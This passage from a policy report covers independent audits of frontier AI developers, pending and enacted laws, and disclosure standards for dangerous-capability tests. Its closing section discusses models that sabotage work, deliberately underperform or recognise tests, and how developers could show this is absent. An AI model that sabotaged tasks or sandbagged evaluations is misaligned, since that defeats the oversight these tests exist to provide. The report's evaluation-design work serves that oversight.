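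In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Aswad (2026) also asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. According to IT之家, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and devoted much of its investor presentation to safety, so a favorable report from METR could be worth a great deal of money to the company. But the publicity also makes it harder for Anthropic to remove METR, since investors and journalists would want to know why.

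In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, doubts that outsiders can yet "audit" safety. She says companies don't make structured, standardized claims that someone could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She argues that the field can't develop such standards while it relies on opaque judgment. On this view, even a perfectly independent reviewer would not be enough, because experts can learn whose judgment to trust only if they can see the evidence behind it.

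### What companies have promised and what laws require

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they accepted in December. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

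The promises are voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything. The accord may still make outside review normal at companies that have had little of it.

Voluntary access can vary from one model or reviewer to the next. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry group, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which lets the developer choose the timing and depth. Anthropic refused UK pre-release testing of its model Mythos 5.1. A UK committee has requested METR's unredacted report. Unless a law gives outsiders a right to test a model or read a document, they need the developer's consent.

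**California's SB 53**, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An outside review could help the state's attorney general find such statements.

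**The EU Code of Practice** goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early enough but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators. The developer still chooses the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the AI Act another way.

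**New York's bill A11636** would create a stronger duty, but it is not law. The New York State Assembly (2026) referred it to its Committee on Science and Technology on July 29, 2026. If it does not pass by the end of the year, it will lapse with the two-year legislative term and have to be reintroduced.

Under the bill, a large developer would have to hire an outside verifier every year to assess whether it had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would also have to say whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the findings. The verifier would get unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. A developer could not make payment depend on the result, and until 2029 neither side could have a financial stake in the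 other.

From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that a state office had accredited for their expertise and their ability to handle conflicts of interest. The office could also ban a verifier's employees from taking a job with a developer for some time after they leave the verifier. Reviewers may be lenient with a company they hope to work for, and such a ban addresses this conflict where rules about fees don't.

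The public would get only a summary, within 60 days after the verifier finished the report. The attorney general and the state office could read the full version, but the bill would let agencies withhold it from public records requests. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty alone would be a weak deterrent for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

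Under the bill, developers would still choose their verifiers and normally pay them, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Accreditation may not prevent the same result, because Gujarat already certified its pollution auditors before the experiment and false readings were still common.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | New York bill, from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
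| **Who chooses the reviewer?** | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic, if METR agrees | The developer, from an accredited list |
| **Who pays?** | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, though developers provide free tokens | Normally the developer |
| **Who gets the full findings?** | The regulator | The regulator | METR and Anthropic | The developer, and the state on request |
| **Can the company replace the reviewer?** | Yes | No | Yes, or have none | Yes, but it must have one |

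A central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If every large developer paid a fixed levy into it, and an independent body used the money to hire reviewers, no developer could punish a reviewer by withholding the fee. The body could assign reviewers at random where several had the right expertise. It could also pay a second team to recheck part of each review, which would give reviewers a reason to be accurate even if they hoped to work with the developer again.

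### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

An honest review may change nothing if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to measure how companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

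The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding.

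This is a strict definition, and companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so. For example, a developer might reasonably keep quiet about a new defense against jailbreaks to avoid helping attackers. But the true response rate would reach half only if companies had quietly fixed at least 65 of the 154. The researchers looked only at public evidence, so they can't tell whether this happened.

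The 86% also combines reports by very different reviewers. An academic who tests a public model from outside may have no contact at the company, while an embedded evaluator can raise a problem with the people responsible for it. The response rate for embedded evaluators might be higher, though a study of this kind would miss some of what they achieve. In response to METR's questions, for instance, Anthropic corrected its report's account of how it had trained a model but did not add a safeguard.

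Governments also responded to few of the findings. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one of those cases. In Gujarat, a regulator received every audit and could act on it, so honest reports under the new terms could lead to cleaner plants.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking that companies have fixed the problems. These procedures need not give the reviewer power over the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't enforce its recommendations. But the Secretary of Transportation is legally required to answer each recommendation the board addresses to the Secretary in writing within 90 days, say whether the department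 will carry it out, and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI developers would let the public tell whether a company had fixed a problem, rejected the finding or ignored it.

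## What is the least a developer must disclose?

Some of the evidence behind a safety claim is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, and no reviewer could read all of it. Developers therefore have to leave things out, and they have few rules for doing so. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI tests as "only beginning to emerge".

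Two proposals are more concrete than most. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a model report should contain about chemical and biological tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what a developer may claim if it withholds the evidence.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with comments from 23 outside experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover *benchmarks*, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks.

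| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability the test concerns, scores that would rule the ability in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget |
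| Performance | 3 | Average or highest score, error bars, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Number, qualifications and scores of human experts, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements among staff |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only if people graded the answers and others only if a model did. Most criteria have a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a higher one, worth a full point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and the full point also requires the number of runs. All of this has to be in the model report itself, so human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test don't count.

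A developer can leave out hazardous details and still get credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's attestation. It can also black out parts of a sample question. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the redactions hide which pathogen the question is about, but a reader can still see the kind of task and how detailed a good answer has to be.

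McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it gets full marks on every STREAM criterion. A report with full marks on 19 of 20 criteria would score 95%, but that score could mislead readers if the report left out the result that would have changed its conclusion.

The score also measures only how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could score well by describing the "hibiscus" test in perfect detail, but anyone who read the description would know at once that the test was worthless. The purpose of the standard is to let readers find such flaws.

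### How real reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped write STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

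| Report | Best-documented test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These companies were among the most open at the time. Some others had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to grade. The three developers also wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are getting more detailed. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each biology test.

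The grades involve some judgment. Two people graded most of the tests independently and then discussed their differences with a third person, and the companies could object before publication. Even so, Reed and colleagues expect reasonable readers to disagree with some of the results.

### When nobody may see the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their proposal for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Anyone who submits a paper with a safety claim about a leading model would fill in a *claim inventory*. For each claim, they would list the material needed to check it and who can see it. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which graders and monitors, and what remains uncertain. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers.

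| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Any conclusion the results justify |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full material for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
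| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reason for secrecy | Background only, never "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

The restricted tier contains the most important rule, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call *right-scaling*. A claim may be only as strong as the evidence that someone outside can review. A developer that lets nobody see its weapons tests may say that it ran them, but not that they show the model is below a threshold. Without this rule, a developer can benefit from secrecy, because nobody can find fault with evidence they haven't seen. Reviewers would check that authors chose the right tier, since some might call harmless material sensitive to avoid publishing it.

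An invented example shows how the controlled tier would work. The authors claim that a model called Frontier-7B does not exceed a danger threshold, based on 2,400 prompts. A confidential panel receives the prompts, the grading instructions, the score for each prompt and access to the tested model. It finds the claim adequately supported within its scope, but publishes three caveats:

- The authors did not test the model as an agent.
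- They did not check whether it recognized the test.
- The grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, and the authors did not allow for this.

If the grader erred at that rate throughout, it misgraded about 192 of the 2,400 answers. If every error shifted the score in the same direction, the true score would be eight points from the published one. A reader would want to know whether the published score was at least that far from the threshold, but the example doesn't include this.

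The rule would bind only authors who want to publish at NeurIPS, but developers make most of their safety claims in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy peer review gives them. A company could still move its boldest claim from the paper to the model report, but a regulator or journalist can apply right-scaling to any document without the conference's help.

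### One test for what belongs on the list

STREAM aims for good reporting, and the claim inventory lets authors propose what each claim needs, but neither sets a minimum. One way to derive a minimum is to ask, for each item a developer might disclose, whether a false claim could go undetected without it. The eight items below come from applying that test to the faults reviewers have found in AI evaluations. They are this report's analysis, and no one has adopted them as a standard.

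Suppose a developer announces that its model is below the threshold for biological misuse. It reports as evidence that the model scored 48% on 108 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and says that a score of 54% would have been dangerous.

| Item | What the developer could otherwise hide or miss | Who must see it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting result, fixed in advance | It chose the threshold after seeing the score | The public |
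| Model version and active safeguards | It tested a weaker model, or one that refused to answer | The public, with an insider to confirm the match |
| Test questions | They have little to do with weapons, or the model learned to fail them | A confidential reviewer, with one redacted example for the public |
| Harness and elicitation | The software cut off answers, or the testers made little effort | A confidential reviewer, with tools and budgets made public |
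| All runs, with error bars | It published the lowest of many scores | The public, with an insider to check the logs |
| Human baseline | The threshold is higher than the skill an attacker needs | The public |
| Transcripts | The grader marked correct answers wrong | A confidential reviewer |
| Expiry conditions | The claim was true at release but no longer is | The public |

Some of STREAM's criteria fail this test. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how their models will improve, to state how long staff had to consider the results, and to describe internal disagreements. Knowing, for example, that three of eight team members had objected would help a reviewer decide where to look. But a reviewer who has all eight items could still find a false claim without knowing about the objection.

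### What the public needs

The developer must explain its choice of refuting result. It should say which attacker it has in mind, what that attacker lacks, and why a model that fails this test could not supply it. Without that explanation, a reader can check the number 48 but not the reasoning that connects troubleshooting to weapons.

Developers may object that they weigh many kinds of evidence and can't reduce the decision to one score. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which they may later revise. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. These include beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Developers can still use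 judgment under such a rule, but they have to explain any departure from it.

Readers can calculate **error bars** if they know the number of questions. With 108 questions, a score of 48% has a 95% interval from about 39% to 57%. That interval includes the 54% threshold, so the example claim fails. Astra's score of 41.36% on a test of the same size has an interval from about 32% to 51%, which is entirely below the threshold. Running the same 108 questions again would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test.

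**The human baseline** lets readers compare a model's score with human performance. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model did better than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts had taken a harder version. Still, readers could not have known from Google's chart that the model was near expert level.

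A baseline can also make a model look safer than it is. If the experts answered only questions in their own specialty while the model answered all of them, the experts' scores, and any threshold derived from them, would be higher. Small groups add uncertainty. With 19 people, as in OpenAI's ProtocolQA baseline, a 95% interval for the 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score to the best. Publishing all 19 scores would let readers see how wide that range is.

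**Expiry conditions** are necessary because a model's abilities can change after release. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers point out that DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made its model safe. They wanted the case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it. In one of STREAM's invented examples, users find ways to improve a model's scores by a factor of 1.3 within three to four months, which would take that model from 48% to about 62%.

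The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI developers, gives good reasons to update a report, including further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents, and better test methods. Companies that sign it must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### What a confidential reviewer needs

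The usual objection to disclosing test questions is that people could misuse them, since a good test of weapons knowledge may include some of that knowledge. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, distinguishes three audiences. The public gets a description of how the test makers wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless artificial examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need to know the weaknesses in detail so that they can fix them.

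Even one redacted question from a private test would help the public understand what the test measures. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 describes a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, and those abilities matter to an attacker in different ways.

Sometimes the questions have to stay secret from the developer too. A developer that knows them can train its model to do badly on those topics, and the model may still be able to help with others. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that tested Astra, therefore keeps some tasks entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. For other private tests it withholds the solutions, and it reports only overall scores so that developers can't train on particular tasks. If the model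 in the example scored 48% on the known questions and 65% on hidden ones of similar difficulty, the reviewer would have good reason to reject the claim.

ISED warns that holding back a few test questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar questions for training. It says that only withholding a large share of the test substantially reduces this risk.

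**Harness and elicitation.** A test's format can hide a difference between models. In its report on o3, OpenAI described a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the first result might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have known about it, but OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

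*A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, EvalEval's live version of the database that Reuel and colleagues built, shows that 78% of results still lack at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation.

Developers can reasonably treat their best elicitation methods as trade secrets, and some of those methods might help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest giving full details to an independent body, which would then publicly confirm that the testers had followed good practice. The public would still need basic facts, such as which tools the model had and how much computing power it could use.

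*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends narrowly defined redaction rights, which would make it harder for a developer to remove unfavorable findings by calling them trade secrets. SecureBio similarly lets developers point out confidential business information before it publishes a report, but gives them no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavorable finding.

**Transcripts** let a reviewer check the grading, and a sample is often enough. The EU code requires companies to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five samples will usually reveal a large fault. For example, the rule that rejected dollar signs in Singh's math test misgraded about a third of the answers, so five random samples would have had about an 87% chance of including a misgraded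 answer. But if a grader gets 10% of the answers wrong, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an error (1 − 0.9⁵), and a reviewer would need 29 for a 95% chance. The reviewer should also pick the sample, since a developer could choose five answers that look fine.

The public also needs to know who the reviewer is and who pays them, because it has to take the reviewer's word for several items. ISED includes disclosure of conflicts of interest in its minimum requirements for evaluation reports.

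### What only an insider can confirm

A developer could report every item on the list and still lie about which model it tested or how many times it ran the test. Someone with access to the developer's records has to check both, at least until cryptographic proofs become practical for long tests.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses reports on models that companies use only internally. It acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm such a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published report gives regulators a written record to use if its claims turn out to be false.

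This argument works only for statements specific enough to be proved false, such as "We ran this test five times." California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but "We tested the model extensively" is too vague to prove false. A written record also does little against honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about how it had trained its model. Someone still has to ask questions inside the company to catch those.

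If the model in the example had scored about 41%, the public part of the disclosure could be short:

> Before testing, we told a government institute that we would add safeguards if our model scored 54% or more on 108 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, which we believe is the main skill a novice lacks. That threshold is the 80th percentile of scores from 20 scientists with doctorates, who had eight hours and internet access. We tested the released model with its refusals removed. In the only five runs we made, it scored 40%, 41%, 41%, 42% and 43% (95% interval for the average: 32% to 51%). The scientists' individual scores, a redacted sample question and the model's tools and token limits are in the appendix. The institute takes no money from us. It has the questions and software, regraded 60 answers of its choice and checked our logs. This claim expires after six months, or earlier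 if we retrain the model, give it new tools or raise its token limit.

A biologist could still dispute the statement about what a novice lacks. If that statement is wrong, the developer may keep its claim about troubleshooting but must withdraw its claim about biological misuse.

### Cost and release schedules

Most of the public items take little extra work, because a developer that runs a careful test already has them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. The EU code also requires its signatories to give the AI Office much of the material on the list, including how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how its scores compare with human ones. It allows redactions in these reports only where national security laws require them. For signatories, the extra work is mainly preparing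 a public version and arranging for a second reviewer.

Confidential review takes more time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their panel would need 40 to 60 hours for each paper, and they would start with at most five papers per conference. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took more than 600 hours for a single round of comments. The tenfold difference suggests that 60 hours may be too few for a difficult claim, even though a panel that checks one claim has less to do than a team that reviews a whole safety case.

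A review need not delay every release by weeks. Before the test, the developer only has to specify what result would refute its safety claim. It could disclose the rest on a fixed date after release, if it can still withdraw the model or add safeguards. Similarly, the EU code lets a company deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim version without delay. Late disclosure would be a bad rule for a model with public weights, because the developer can't take them back if a reviewer finds a mistake two weeks after release.

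*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that greater demands may make developers less willing to take part voluntarily. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that readers learn something about a claim when the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. That is a good answer to a company that still wants to make a strong claim, but it is less useful against one that stops making claims. Public grades could even encourage companies to stay silent, since the companies that Reed and colleagues marked down had published far more than those they couldn't grade. A grader can partly correct for this by listing the companies that published nothing and giving them zero.

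### Filling in the form

Developers can satisfy any checklist with answers that tell the reader nothing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions, such as what experience the people who wrote the test questions had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Almost any sentence would satisfy a broader question, such as whether the report describes how the developer made the test. McCaslin and colleagues also had five people grade two real reports with a draft of the standard, and rewrote criteria that were unclear.

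A developer can answer even a narrow question without saying anything useful. It might write that it used "custom fine-tuning" to draw out the model's abilities, which could mean a few hours of training on the wrong data. STREAM gives full credit only if the report describes the data. A developer could also report a threshold so high that no current model would reach it, and although that entry would be complete, only a reader who knew the subject would object.

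A reviewer can test the form by picking a few entries and asking for the records behind them. If the developer reports that three experts checked the grading, the reviewer can ask for their marks. This works better than a longer form because inventing consistent records is harder than writing another paragraph. ISED warns that very rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming.

### What changes for claims about a model's tendencies

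STREAM applies to tests of ability, but not to attempts to break a model's safeguards or studies of how much a model helps novices. For claims about what a model tends to do, such as "our model does not sabotage the work we give it", most of the eight items change.

**Model version.** A reviewer testing what a model can do wants a version that doesn't refuse requests, but one testing what it tends to do needs the version people use, because removing refusals may change its behavior. For the second kind of test, the reviewer also needs the model's usual instructions, tools and memory, and a description of who uses it and who checks its work. DeepMind's safety case on scheming did not include that description.

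The developer must state in advance what result would refute its claim. There is no human score to derive a threshold from, so the developer has to name a rate. Suppose it claims that its model sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000 and plans 3,000 independent trials. By the rule of three, zero failures would be barely enough to support the claim. A single failure would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, which is too high to support it. The developer therefore also has to define sabotage in advance, so that it can't later reclassify an awkward case as a bug.

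Instead of using human scores as the baseline, the developer can report how often its testers catch a model known to be dangerous, as Kaur suggests. Here, that would be a model trained to sabotage tasks.

**Training record.** This item is not on the list for abilities, but it meets the same criterion. If training included a penalty like the one Google applied by accident, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of good behavior. Only someone with access to the training records can confirm that training included no such penalty.

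**Transcripts** should include the model's raw reasoning and, if possible, its activations. Records of real use are valuable too, but they contain customers' private data, so an insider may have to examine them.

The DeepMind reviewers also criticized the lack of proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. No developer can currently prove this, however much it discloses, so developers should narrow their claims. "Our model does not sabotage our work" might become "We found no sabotage in 3,000 tasks modeled on our engineers' work, and the model mentioned that a task might be a test in 4% of them." A reviewer could check every part of the narrower claim. That claim doesn't show that the model is safe to use without supervision, so a developer that wants to release the model would also need evidence that its monitoring works.
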